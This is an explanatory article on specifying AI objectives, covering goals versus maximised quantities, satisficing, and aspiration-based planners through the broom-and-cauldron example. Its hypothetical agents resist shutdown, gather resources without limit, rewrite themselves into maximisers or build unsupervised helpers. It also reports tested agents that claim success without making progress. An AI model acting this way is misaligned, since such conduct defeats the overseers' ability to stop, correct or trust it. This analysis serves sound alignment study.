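# Specifying objectives for AI agents: goals to satisfy and quantities to maximise

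## What distinguishes a goal that can be satisfied from a quantity to be maximised?

An AI agent's objective is a formal statement of what its behaviour should bring about. Designers write objectives in two broad forms. A satisfiable goal is a condition that is either met or not met, such as a parcel being at the door or a program passing its tests, and no outcome counts as better than meeting it. A scalar objective is a single quantity, such as profit or distance travelled, of which more always counts as better. The difference matters for safety because an agent maximising an open-ended quantity can always gain from more effort and resources, whereas an agent pursuing a condition seems to have nothing left to gain once it holds. Work on the subject comes from decision theory (the study of rational choice under uncertainty), reinforcement learning (in which programs learn from numerical feedback)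 and AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend).

The difference involves two separate choices, which discussions often conflate. The designer has to decide whether the objective scores if a condition holds or how much there is of something. The designer also has to decide whether the agent should look for the policy that scores highest or accept any policy that scores high enough. These choices can be combined freely, so an agent can seek the best possible score on a pass/fail goal or settle for a moderate amount of an open-ended quantity.

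### Agents, rewards and returns

An agent is a system that observes its environment and acts on it. Its policy is the rule that determines what it does in each situation. Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the interaction as a loop in which the agent uses its policy to choose an action, receives an observation from the environment, and updates its internal state.

The standard model of this loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of moving from one state to another under each action, and a reward function R(s, a), which gives a number for taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent in an MDP sees the full state, but in the partially observable version it gets only a noisy or incomplete reading, like a robot in a maze that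 sees only what is in front of it.

Rewards arrive one step at a time, and the agent's performance depends on their total, the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so finishing sooner earns more even when there is only one reward to collect. Some tasks are episodic and end when the system enters a terminal state. Others may run forever, and for these the average reward per step replaces the sum.

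Because chance affects what happens, a policy does not fix the return, only how likely each return is. The usual aim in reinforcement learning is therefore the policy with the highest expected return, which *Reinforcement Learning* identifies as an instance of a much older principle, the maximisation of expected utility. A utility function gives each outcome a number so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. The expected utility of an option weights those numbers by their probabilities:

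EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

A maximiser is an agent that picks the policy with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* credits this principle to Bernoulli in 1738 and illustrates it with a bet that loses €10 or wins €20. If utility is money, the bet is worth €5 at even odds and nothing if the chance of losing rises to two-thirds.

### The broom and the cauldron

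Writers on alignment often use an example from Disney's version of *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom carries water until the workshop floods. *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment concepts, turns the story into a decision problem. The broom has until 1 pm, and its utility is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full and 0 otherwise. *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, a set of talk slides by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies long-term AI risk, adds a rule for choosing an action. The broom calculates the expected utility of each available action and outputs one with roughly the highest value.

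In the MDP for this problem, each state records the water level, the broom's position and whether its bucket is full. The actions are fetching, pouring and waiting, and the transition probabilities account for spills and leaks. A pass/fail reward gives 1 at the deadline if the cauldron is at least 90% full, and 0 otherwise. If P is the probability of success and there is no discounting, the expected return is P × 1 + (1 − P) × 0 = P, so maximising the pass/fail reward means maximising the probability of passing. The scalar alternative gives one point for every litre delivered, so its return is the total number of litres, limited only by the available time and water.

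Soares compares the broom's utility function with a sketch of the human's. Both assign 1 to a full cauldron and 0 to an empty one, but the human's also assigns −10 if the workshop floods, +0.2 if the result is funny and −1,000,000 if someone gets killed, along with many other terms left unwritten. The broom's function omits all of these. A goal to be satisfied can have the same fault as a quantity to be maximised, because a designer can forget about flooding just as easily when writing a condition as when counting litres.

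### What the objective scores, and how the agent picks

Some invented figures help to separate the two choices. Suppose the cauldron holds 100 litres and the broom has three policies open to it:

- It carries ten ten-litre buckets and stops. This delivers 100 litres and has a 96% chance of leaving the cauldron at least 90% full.
- It carries ten buckets, looks for leaks and tops up where necessary. This delivers 101 litres on average and has a 99% chance of success.
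- It diverts a stream through the workshop. This delivers 5,000 litres but has only a 90% chance of success, because the torrent may knock the cauldron over.

| What the objective scores | The agent picks the best policy | The agent accepts any policy that is good enough |
|---|---|---|
| **Met or not met:** 1 if at least 90% full, otherwise 0 | Highest chance of success: ten buckets and a leak check | At least a 95% chance of success: ten buckets, with or without the check |
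| **More is better:** litres delivered | Most expected litres: the stream | At least 100 expected litres: any of the three |

The same three options give four different answers. Arbital has a name for each of the two choices. A "satisficing utility function" is one on which no outcome is better than satisfactory, which describes the upper row of the table. An "expected utility satisficer" is an agent that accepts any policy whose expected utility reaches a threshold, which describes the right-hand column. Some of the confusion between them comes from the similar names, and some from the fact that "has an expected utility of at least 0.95" is also a condition that a policy either meets or doesn't. But that condition concerns the policy's prospects, whereas "the cauldron is at least 90% full" concerns the state of the world.

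Moving from the lower row to the upper one makes a large difference here because it removes any reward for the stream's extra 4,900 litres, but it does not make the agent moderate. The pass/fail maximiser rejects the plain ten buckets to gain three percentage points, and it would likewise favour any further precaution that raised the probability, so a full cauldron may not stop the broom. Arbital's standard example of the opposite corner, where more is better and the agent seeks the most, is an order to make as many paperclips as possible, which covers every paperclip anywhere in space and future time.

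The right-hand column has its own weakness, because a threshold sets a minimum but no maximum. A goal of at least 100 litres therefore doesn't rule out the stream. Arbital concedes that flooding the whole workshop could also satisfy the pass/fail goal, provided the flood filled the cauldron reliably enough. In the figures above, only the risk of knocking the cauldron over rules out the stream.

### Two senses of "preference satisfaction"

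Much writing on alignment describes the aim as satisfying human preferences, and the phrase can mean either of two things.

One meaning of "satisfied" comes from the philosophy of desire. On what Farokhi Kakesh (2023) calls the standard view in *Desire satisfaction and its discontents*, a desire that p is satisfied if and only if p obtains. Shaw's *Desire and Satisfaction* adds that on this view the desire is otherwise frustrated. Satisfaction in this sense has no degrees: if Tom wants to eat, he either eats or does not. Goals in classical AI planning are also either met or not. Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* treats a goal as a proposition. An achievement goal must be true in some final state (Sam has coffee), and a maintenance goal must be true in every state along the way (nobody gets hurt).

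Even this simple picture has critics. In *Getting What You Want*, Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019) describe Millie, who wants to drink milk. If she drinks spoiled milk, "Millie drinks milk" is true but her desire is unsatisfied. Shaw describes Tom, who loses his desire to eat and goes to bed without food. The standard view counts his earlier desire as frustrated, which sounds wrong. Farokhi Kakesh defends the standard view against both kinds of case. Whichever side is right about desire, the cases are a practical warning to anyone writing a goal for a machine. A cauldron filled with ditchwater meets the condition "at least 90% full", and so does a full cauldron whose owner no longer wants it filled.

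The other meaning comes from economics and decision theory, where a preference is a comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes the basic form, "A prefers X to Y", from notions such as "is desired", which evaluate one item alone. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) shows why theorists of well-being moved from desires to preferences. Suppose a person's life goes better the more of her desires are satisfied, and she strongly wants a good job and weakly wants a new bicycle. Each would satisfy one desire, so the theory implies that they would improve her life equally, which is absurd. Counting the percentage of desires satisfied has the same problem. A ranking avoids it, because she prefers the job without the bicycle to the bicycle without the job.

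Replacing a single desire with a ranking of outcomes changes what "satisfaction" means. A single desire can be completely fulfilled, whereas satisfying a ranking means getting as high in it as possible. A satisfiable goal is a special case, a ranking with two tiers in which all outcomes with a full cauldron tie for the top. Most human rankings have more tiers. For example, Poole and Mackworth's Sam prefers cappuccino to black coffee and black coffee to tea, and will accept more mess in the kitchen if the coffee is exceptionally good.

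### Why a ranking usually becomes a number

Sam's ranking of the drinks is enough for a robot that always knows what it will produce, but not for one that faces risk. Suppose the robot can either make black coffee for certain or try an unreliable machine that makes a cappuccino four times out of five and otherwise leaves time only for tea. The ranking does not settle which option is better.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern published the standard solution in 1944. If cappuccino has a utility of 1 and tea has a utility of 0, the utility of black coffee is the chance of a cappuccino, with tea as the alternative, that Sam would consider exactly as good as a guaranteed black coffee. If that chance is 70%, black coffee has a utility of 0.7. The machine's expected utility is higher, at 0.8, so the robot should try the machine.

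This works only if the person's preferences meet certain conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in its entry on bounded rationality. The person must be able to compare any two prospects, and the comparisons must be transitive, so if P is at least as good as Q, and Q is at least as good as R, then P is at least as good as R. If a prospect lies between two others, some mixture of those two must be exactly as good as it, as with Sam's 70%. Mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportion, must not change their order. If these conditions hold, there is a utility function on which one prospect is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. Choosing the prospect the person ranks highest is then the same as maximising expected utility.

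In modern utility theory, utility is a number that only records preferences. The theory starts from the preferences and constructs the number to fit them. Earlier economists thought of utility as a quantity of pleasure and derived preferences from it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences.

Machine learning also needs a number for a more practical reason. Its methods improve a system by raising or lowering one. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call the dominant practice in alignment "preferentist". They say that techniques such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs, assume that a reward or utility function represents human preferences well, and then optimise that function. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) still describes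 this approach as the dominant technical paradigm.

However, the step to a number can fail because it rests on assumptions about the person. One is that they can compare all prospects, but someone may have no answer when asked to weigh the destruction of the pyramids at Giza against the extinction of the giant panda. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) raises a different objection, that an ordering omits the reasons behind it. For example, a ranking of drinks is the same whether Sam dislikes tea or is allergic to it.

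### Simon and "good enough"

The idea that an agent might stop short of the best option comes from Herbert Simon, an economist who also did early work in artificial intelligence. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon objected that the classical theory requires a chooser to attach a definite pay-off to every possible outcome, rank all the pay-offs, and usually know the probabilities as well. He saw no evidence that people do this, or could, in situations of any complexity.

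Simon's replacement starts with a pay-off that takes only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. A man selling his house might regard $15,000 or more as satisfactory and anything less as unsatisfactory, a boundary Simon called the aspiration level. The chooser looks for a set of satisfactory outcomes, then for an action whose possible outcomes all fall within that set. If options come up one after another, he takes the first satisfactory one. A chess player who works this way needs only a good move, not necessarily the best one. When Simon tried the method on two middle-game positions, where sixteen moves allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations, he had to examine fewer than 100 continuations in each.

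Simon first used the verb "satisfice" in 1956. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), a survey of more than sixty years of research on the idea, defines it as searching for an alternative that meets an aspiration level without optimising. Simon expected this level to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and to fall when they are scarce.

Simon had two main answers to the objection that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000. First, offers may come one at a time, so that the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. Second, where each extra dollar matters less than the last, a two-valued pay-off may be a fair approximation to the seller's real one. In an appendix, he also showed that a fully informed seller would set each day's acceptance price equal to the expected sale price from waiting. That result fits the view of many economists that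 satisficing is really maximisation with the cost of searching included. Simon replied that real choosers generally do not know those costs.

Simon's house seller makes both of the table's choices at once, scoring each offer as pass or fail and taking the first that passes. Separating the two choices matters only when offers are uncertain. Compare a firm offer of $16,000 with a buyer who is equally likely to pay $32,000 or to withdraw, leaving the seller nothing. A seller who scores offers in dollars and accepts any expected price of at least $15,000 will take either. A seller who scores 1 for any price of at least $15,000 has an expected score of 1 from the firm offer and 0.5 from the gamble, so a threshold of 0.95 admits only the firm offer. Simon's own procedure is stricter, since it requires every possible outcome to be satisfactory. Under that procedure, a broom that can never quite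 rule out a hidden leak would find no acceptable policy, a difficulty that Arbital's 95% rule avoids.

The reasons for satisficing have also changed since the 1950s. Simon wanted to describe creatures that lack the capacity to maximise. Alignment researchers worry about agents with more than enough capacity, and hope that a threshold will limit their effort and side effects. That hope needs separate support, because Simon's argument depends on computation being scarce.

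### Target states and success metrics

For agents that learn, the word "goal" is also ambiguous between a target state, which is a state of the world the agent's actions aim at, and a success metric, which is a quantity that measures how good a state is. When a person eats an ice cream, the eating is the target state, and the value the brain's reward signal conveys is the success metric. In reinforcement learning, the reward function supplies the metric, and the target states are the states the learned policy steers towards.

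The distinction between target states and success metrics is separate from the distinction between satisfiable goals and scalar objectives. A pass/fail reward, for example, is a success metric with only two values. The form of the training reward also does not determine the form of the goal that the agent acquires. A broom trained on litres delivered has an open-ended metric, but it may learn to pursue a definite state, such as an empty bucket above the cauldron. Conversely, a broom trained on a pass/fail reward could in principle learn to raise the water level as far as it will go.

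Expected utility theory does not need this distinction, because it takes preferences as given and uses one function both to describe what the agent wants and to measure how well it is doing. The same is true of the broom in Soares's slides, whose decision rule contains its utility function directly. Training does not guarantee that what the agent wants will match the metric, because it uses the metric to adjust a policy, and the target states emerge from that process.

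## Does an agent stop once its goal is met?

An agent that maximises its probability of success may keep acting after its goal appears to be met. Suppose a broom scores 1 for a full cauldron and 0 for anything less. It would gain nothing from more water if it were certain that the cauldron was full, but it is never quite certain. A maximiser with this goal picks the policy with the highest probability of success, and it can nearly always raise that probability slightly. The broom may therefore still have reason to fetch more water when the cauldron looks full to anyone watching.

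### Why another bucket scores higher

To keep the numbers simple, give the broom a 100-litre bucket, so that one trip fills the cauldron. After that trip the broom is 99% confident of success. The other 1% covers possibilities such as a leak, a faulty camera or a false memory of having poured. Suppose that each further bucket halves the remaining doubt. The probability of success after n buckets is then

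P(n) = 1 − 0.01/2ⁿ⁻¹

| Buckets poured | Probability that the cauldron is full | Gain from the latest bucket | Litres delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 200 |
| 3 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 300 |
| 4 | 0.99875 | 0.00125 | 400 |
| 10 | 0.99998 | 0.00002 | 1,000 |

*Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) describes a broom tasked with filling a cauldron. The broom is 99.9% sure of success but uses any spare resources to raise that figure, in case the cauldron leaks or "full" means slightly above the brim. Each time it compares stopping with pouring once more, it rates pouring higher. The gains shrink, but a maximiser takes the better option however small the gain.

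No finite amount of evidence can raise an agent's confidence to 1. Suppose the broom initially thinks the cauldron is as likely to be full as not, and its camera is 99 times as likely to show a full cauldron when the cauldron is full as when it isn't. If the camera shows a full cauldron, the odds that it is full rise from 1:1 to 99:1, a probability of 99%. Further evidence can multiply the odds again, but any finite odds correspond to a probability below 1. Arbital reaches the same conclusion from Cromwell's rule, which warns against giving any claim about the world a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Because certainty is out of reach, there can be an endless series of policies, each more laborious and slightly better than the last.

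The litres objective keeps the broom pouring for a different reason. Every bucket adds another 100 litres, and this would be true even if the broom had perfect knowledge. A pass/fail broom with perfect knowledge would reach a score of 1 after the first bucket, and would then score the same whether it stopped or kept pouring. The litres broom also gains as much from the hundredth bucket as from the first, whereas the pass/fail broom without perfect knowledge can gain at most another 0.01 after its first bucket, so even a tiny penalty for effort would eventually make it stop.

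A deadline is only a partial fix. If only the water level at 1 pm counts, the broom gains nothing by acting afterwards, but until then it still does best by using everything it can. In the cartoon, Mickey tries to destroy the broom, which repairs itself and creates helpers that keep pouring water. Soares considers this realistic for a capable maximiser, because being shut down would lower its expected score.

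The argument also applies to goals beyond the cauldron example. Arbital's *Mild optimization* applies it to an AI that scores 1 if at least one car is pink and prefers a 0.9999 chance of success to a 0.999 chance. It also argues more generally that an agent will use up all the energy it can reach if every option has a better alternative that uses one more erg (a very small unit of energy). *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it always prefers becoming more certain that there are ten to doing nothing.

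*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives two more reasons an AI might never stop working. An AI told to paint a car red might build defences so that nobody could ever repaint it. And one goal that it can't fully satisfy is enough to keep an AI with many goals working. If a broom scores 1 for a full cauldron plus a thousandth of a point for every litre delivered anywhere, its total score has no maximum, even though the cauldron contributes at most 1.

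This assumes that some further action always helps, which isn't guaranteed. Extra water could crack the cauldron, and draining the village well could lead the villagers to intervene. Where such risks outweigh the gain in confidence, the broom does better to stop adding water, although it would still benefit from safer precautions such as a second camera. Rounding could also end the sequence. In standard double-precision arithmetic, the formula above gives exactly 1 at the 49th bucket. This limit comes from how the computer stores numbers, and a program that stored the doubt instead of the confidence could continue for more than a thousand buckets.

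Agents built on current models sometimes carry on after finishing, but apparently for other reasons. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), which classifies agent failures, lists the "termination miss", in which an assistant keeps reasoning or calling tools after producing its final answer, as well as the opposite fault of stopping too early. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested models as embodied agents, which move around, handle objects and must report when they have finished. InternVL3.5-38B met the goal in 399 episodes but failed to report it in 201 of them, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro had only 4 such failures. After meeting the goal, InternVL mostly kept navigating, which looks more like wandering than checking. Other episodes ended with a report of success despite no progress. These are failures to recognise when a task is complete, and a model could overcome them and still be just as inclined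 to seek certainty.

### A threshold allows stopping but doesn't require it

If the broom is a satisficer instead of a maximiser, it accepts any policy with at least a 0.95 chance of success. Pouring one bucket has a 0.99 chance, so the broom may pour once and stop. But the threshold sets no upper limit, so pouring ten buckets or causing a reliable flood would also be acceptable, and the rule doesn't favour any acceptable policy over another.

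Ties are rare for a maximiser, but a satisficer faces them almost all the time, so its behaviour depends heavily on how it breaks them. Simon's chooser takes the first satisfactory option it finds, so the outcome depends on the order of the search. A rule that favoured the quickest policy would choose the flood if opening a sluice took less time than carrying a bucket.

Armstrong, an alignment researcher, later illustrated the problem with an agent that needs an expected utility of only 0.5 and can get it by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. The agent would meet its threshold if it only pressed the button, but also if it first sent out a subagent to turn the universe into cream cheese. People who expect a satisficer to do "the minimum required" are assuming an extra rule, and the designer would have to specify what the agent should minimise.

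Choosing at random among the acceptable options can still favour some kinds of outcome. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that a tendency to keep options open depends on whether a decision rule is retargetable, not on whether it maximises. A rule is retargetable, roughly, if swapping the utilities of different outcomes can redirect its choice. In the paper's example, Pac-Man can die at once or stay alive and then eat either a cherry or an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. A maximiser stays alive in four of the six, because two of the three outcomes require staying alive.

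Turner and Tadepalli also analyse a satisficer that picks at random among acceptable outcomes. If Pac-Man accepts anything worth at least 5, he is certain to survive in two of the six cases and has an even chance in the other four, so death is never more likely than survival. Turner and Tadepalli call staying alive power-seeking because it leaves the agent with more options. Their theorem concerns most ways of assigning utilities, so it can't predict what a particular agent will do, but it does undercut the idea that giving up maximisation is enough to remove the tendency to seek power.

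### Why a satisficer might become a maximiser

One of the policies that pass the threshold may be for the agent to rewrite its own decision rule. Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that this would be an attractive option for an agent able to modify itself. His satisficer values each paperclip equally and has a threshold of 9, which it meets if it is 90% sure of having made ten. The argument runs as follows:

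1. A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility. A satisficer sometimes makes a different one.
2. Expected utility is therefore at least as high if the agent in charge is a maximiser as it is if the agent is a satisficer with the same utility function.
3. If the satisficer has a strategy that reaches its threshold, it can also reach the threshold by turning itself into a maximiser, which will carry out that strategy or a better one.
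4. The strategy may be complicated, while the rewrite may be simple for an agent that already improves itself. Rewriting is then the easier way to reach the threshold.

Armstrong concluded that satisficers are probably as dangerous as maximisers unless their designers find a very good way to rule out this move. But the first three steps show only that the agent would find becoming a maximiser acceptable. The fourth step makes that choice likely only if the agent favours easy policies, and having a threshold does not by itself mean that it does. One reader asked why a satisficer with good enough prospects wouldn't be satisfied to remain one. Armstrong replied that remaining a satisficer might not meet the threshold, since an agent for which it always did would never get anything done.

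Another reader, BruceyB, gave an example in which a satisficer can meet her target only by rewriting herself as a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, appears on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, which she can refuse in order to take 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected total before the toss is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which misses the target. As a maximiser she would hold out for 10, which raises the expected total to 9, so she rewrites herself before the coin lands.

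However, Sally does not need to be rewritten if she judges whole strategies rather than single moves. She can adopt "refuse the 9" in advance and stick to it. Armstrong accepted this point but concluded from it that a satisficer of this kind would already behave like a maximiser in many situations. Sally does so because her target equals the best result available. If her target were 8.5, either strategy would meet it and she could again choose either one.

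Other objections concerned whether the limit should apply to utility itself or to expected utility. An action with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips yields 10 on average, so Armstrong's satisficer accepts it, although it will almost certainly produce none. An agent whose utility stops rising at 9 paperclips would much rather have 9 for certain, and would have no reason to hand control to an ordinary paperclip maximiser that takes such gambles. Armstrong answered that an agent with a capped utility is already a maximiser. It would also be prone to counting its paperclips obsessively, for the same reason that the broom keeps pouring. The two sides were largely discussing different designs, because a cap changes the agent's utility function, whereas a threshold on expected utility changes how it chooses between actions.

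The same problem could arise if the agent built a maximiser to do the work instead of rewriting itself. A reader of Armstrong's post warned that a satisficer might create a resource-gathering helper that carried on unsupervised after its maker was satisfied. *Can we just make it lazy?*, from the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, compares this to a very lazy person who sees an easy way to create a harder-working mind and hand over all the work. Arbital describes satisficing as reflectively consistent, because a satisficer can approve of building another satisficer, but not reflectively stable, because it can also approve of building a maximiser. Sally's case casts doubt even on the consistency, at least for satisficers that judge one move at a time. Arbital adds that maximisation can enter in smaller ways, since at many points in planning, taking the top-ranked solution is as easy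 as taking a random good one.

*It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, another part of the supplement, predicts that penalising an AI for doing more than a problem requires would make it only superficially lazy, and that this laziness would fail in a superintelligent system. The reason given is that "push on the world in this direction" is a simpler structure for planning than "push a little, and build nothing that pushes harder". This prediction is supported by analogy and a reading of past research, but not by any experiment. The accompanying claim that companies earn more from persistent agents than from lazy ones is easier to accept.

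Self-modification could also produce an agent that doesn't maximise. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) analyses agents whose decisions may fall short of the best by a small margin ε. Such an agent can accept a change to itself that does serious damage later, because discounting makes the damage look small today. With discount factor γ, a loss of ε/γᵗ t steps ahead counts as only ε now. In the worst case, the loss grows exponentially until there is no value left to lose. If ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, the agent can obtain at most 100, and the worst-case loss reaches that figure after about 920 steps.

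By contrast, perfect optimisers with slightly mistaken beliefs or goals do not deteriorate in this way. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can change anything about itself at any moment and that nobody corrects it. They also measure the margin from the best available policy, whereas a satisficer's threshold is fixed. Even so, the result is a warning that an agent which tolerates slightly worse options may drift in directions that its designer would not predict and that do not follow from Armstrong's argument.

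### An agent that stays between two bounds

In 2017 Armstrong offered a counterexample to the idea that every agent of this general kind turns into a maximiser. In the counterexample, an agent acts to keep its expected utility between a lower and an upper bound. Becoming a maximiser might push its expected utility above the upper bound, so doing so no longer automatically meets the agent's goal.

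Suppose the agent sees two numbers, each drawn at random between 0 and 1, and must choose one as its utility. Always choosing the larger gives an average utility of 2/3, and choosing at random gives 1/2. An agent whose average utility must be between 0.59 and 0.61 cannot use either policy. It could choose the larger number with probability 0.6 and otherwise choose at random, which gives an average of 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.6.

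Seeing the numbers before choosing can leave such an agent worse off by its own standard. Suppose its bounds are 0.49 and 0.51, so that choosing at random without looking is acceptable. If it looks first and the numbers are 0.8 and 0.9, both choices exceed the upper bound and it has no acceptable option. If it can modify itself beforehand, it can commit to choosing at random whatever the numbers turn out to be, and then seeing them does no harm. If it can't, it may avoid information that a maximiser would use or at worst ignore.

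A similar oddity had come up in the discussion of Armstrong's 2011 post. An agent required never to let its expected utility fall below a threshold would have reason to blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the threshold. A broom with this rule would pour one bucket, reach an expected utility of 0.99 and stop checking the water, since another look might reveal a leak and lower that figure.

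Armstrong claimed only that the two-bound agent does not directly become a maximiser, not that it is useful in itself. In a world without uncertainty, it could still turn itself into a maximiser of a different function, which is 1 inside the bounds and 0 outside them. But the example shows that an upper bound can remove the automatic incentive to maximise the original quantity. Designs that aim at a target range take this idea further.

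### What counts as a task

Yudkowsky combines these concerns in his Arbital definition of a "task", which is a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible by acting on a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. The words "as fully as possible" matter most, because an agent can make some progress on any goal with limited effort. For a task, that limited effort must be enough that doing more would not satisfy the goal any better.

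Arbital applies the test to the cauldron goal with a 1 pm deadline. The goal fails if the broom maximises its chance of success and passes, as far as Arbital can tell, if the broom only has to reach 0.95. Other versions of the goal can fail in other ways:

| What the broom has to achieve | Bounded in space and time? | Fully achievable with limited effort? | A task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many litres as possible, anywhere and for ever | No | No | No |
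| As many litres as possible in the workshop by 1 pm | Yes | No | No |
| The highest possible chance that the cauldron is at least 90% full at 1 pm | Yes | No | No |
| At least a 95% chance that the cauldron is at least 90% full at 1 pm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| At least a 95% chance that the cauldron stays full for ever | No | No | No |

A broom that passes the test can finish, but it may not finish sensibly. For example, nothing in the goal prevents it from destroying the world after 1 pm. Arbital treats limits on excess effort and on side effects as separate safety features, which are easier to add when the goal is a task. The test has to cover the agent's parts as well as its main goal. A broom with a good task might contain a memory-management routine designed to improve efficiency as far as possible, which would have no natural stopping point even after the cauldron was full.

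## Can an agent be built to aim at enough instead of the most?

Because a minimum threshold alone doesn't stop an agent from producing far too much, researchers have proposed several other designs. An aspiration-based planner aims for a target value or range, and counts both too much and too little as a miss. A quantilizer chooses at random among the better options from a trusted source, such as a record of what people do. An agent with a set-point objective loses points for overshooting its target as well as for falling short.

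### Planning towards a target

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) replaces the reward function in a Markov decision process with one or more evaluation metrics, such as litres delivered or euros spent. A metric's total is the sum of its changes over a whole episode. It works like a return, except that nobody assumes a higher total is better.

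The user gives the agent an aspiration set, which contains the acceptable values of the expected total. With one metric this is an interval, such as 9 to 11 litres. With several metrics it can be any convex shape with flat sides, where "convex" means it contains every mixture of its own points. For example, an order for ten pieces of fruit at no more than €1 each becomes the set of (o, a, c) with o, a ≥ 0 and c ≤ o + a = 10, where o counts oranges, a counts apples and c is the cost. The user doesn't have to say how many euros an orange is worth, because the set already defines the acceptable trade-offs.

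To know which targets are within reach, the agent computes feasibility sets. The feasibility set of a state, V(s), contains every expected future total that some policy could achieve from that state. The feasibility set of an action, Q(s, a), contains those that remain possible once the agent takes the action. The agent works backwards from the end of the episode, where the only possible future total is 0:

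Q(s, a) = the average, over possible next states s′, of the change in the metric plus V(s′)

V(s) = every value the agent can get by choosing an action or randomising between actions

With one metric, each feasibility set is an interval that runs from the total a minimiser would get to the total a maximiser would get. The agent then repeats four steps until the episode ends:

1. It takes the target for its current state and sets a target for each candidate action, within that action's feasibility set.
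2. It finds probabilities for the candidate actions such that the average of their targets falls within the state's target.
3. It draws an action at random with those probabilities and carries it out.
4. It sees which state results and gives that state a new target. The rule for doing this ensures that the targets for all the possible next states, together with the changes along the way, average out to the action's target.

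Suppose a broom has to deliver 5 litres on average. If it picks up a jug, its expected total can be anywhere from 0 to 4 litres, depending on what it does next. If it picks up a bucket, the range is 6 to 12. Neither range contains 5, so the broom sets each action's target to the value in its range closest to 5, which is 4 for the jug and 6 for the bucket. To average 5 litres, it must choose the bucket with a probability p that satisfies 4(1 − p) + 6p = 5, so p = ½.

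If the target were 9 litres, the bucket alone would do. Suppose the broom picks it up and then finds out whether it leaks, which has a 50% chance. The feasible totals are 4 to 10 litres with a leak and 8 to 14 without one, so the low ends average 6 and the high ends average 12. Since 9 is halfway between 6 and 12, the broom aims for the midpoint of whichever range it ends up with. That is 7 litres with a leak and 11 without, which average 9. Aiming for 9 in both cases would also satisfy the four steps and give steadier results, but with the proportional rule the agent never has to work out targets for states that didn't occur.

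When the target is an interval, the agent shifts it into each action's range and shrinks it if it doesn't fit. An agent told to deliver at least 95 litres starts as a satisficer, with a target interval from 95 up to the highest feasible total. As the interval shifts and shrinks, its upper end can drop below the most the agent could achieve. This can usefully turn a satisficer into an agent that avoids maximising, whereas Armstrong feared that satisficers would become maximisers.

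After the coin toss, a broom that ends up with the jug has to aim for 4 litres, the most the jug allows, so from then on it must behave exactly like a maximiser, while a broom with the bucket must behave like a minimiser. The algorithm can reduce this drawback by using two more moderate policies to define the ends of the intervals, but some targets then fall out of reach.

### What the proofs and tests cover

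Dima and colleagues prove that their agent fulfils any feasible aspiration in expectation, provided that its model of the world is correct, the environment is finite, and the agent can never return to a state it has left. With many metrics, the exact feasibility sets have complicated shapes, so the agent replaces them with simplices. For d metrics, a simplex has d + 1 corners (a triangle if there are two metrics), and each corner is the expected total of one reference policy. They also prove that suitable reference policies exist for every feasible target. The computation needed to choose an action grows in proportion to the number of actions and as a power of the number of metrics, and does not depend on the number of states.

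They could not prove how long it takes to find the reference policies, so they measured it in random environments. Each environment had ten time steps, two actions in each state and two possible results of each action, which makes about a million end states. Each step changed every metric by a random amount between 0 and 1, and the target was a total of 5 on every metric. They ran 1,000 simulations for each number of metrics from one to eight. With d metrics, the search needed fewer than 2d + 1 attempts on average, which means fewer than 17 for eight metrics. This is an encouraging sign that the agent can be set up without too much computation, but the tests did not measure whether its behaviour was safe.

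### Hitting the target in a bad way

The broom could achieve an expected total of 10 litres by tossing a coin and delivering either nothing or 20 litres, so it might never deliver 10. Such swings may even out for a household that restocks every week, but they could be fatal in a dose of medicine.

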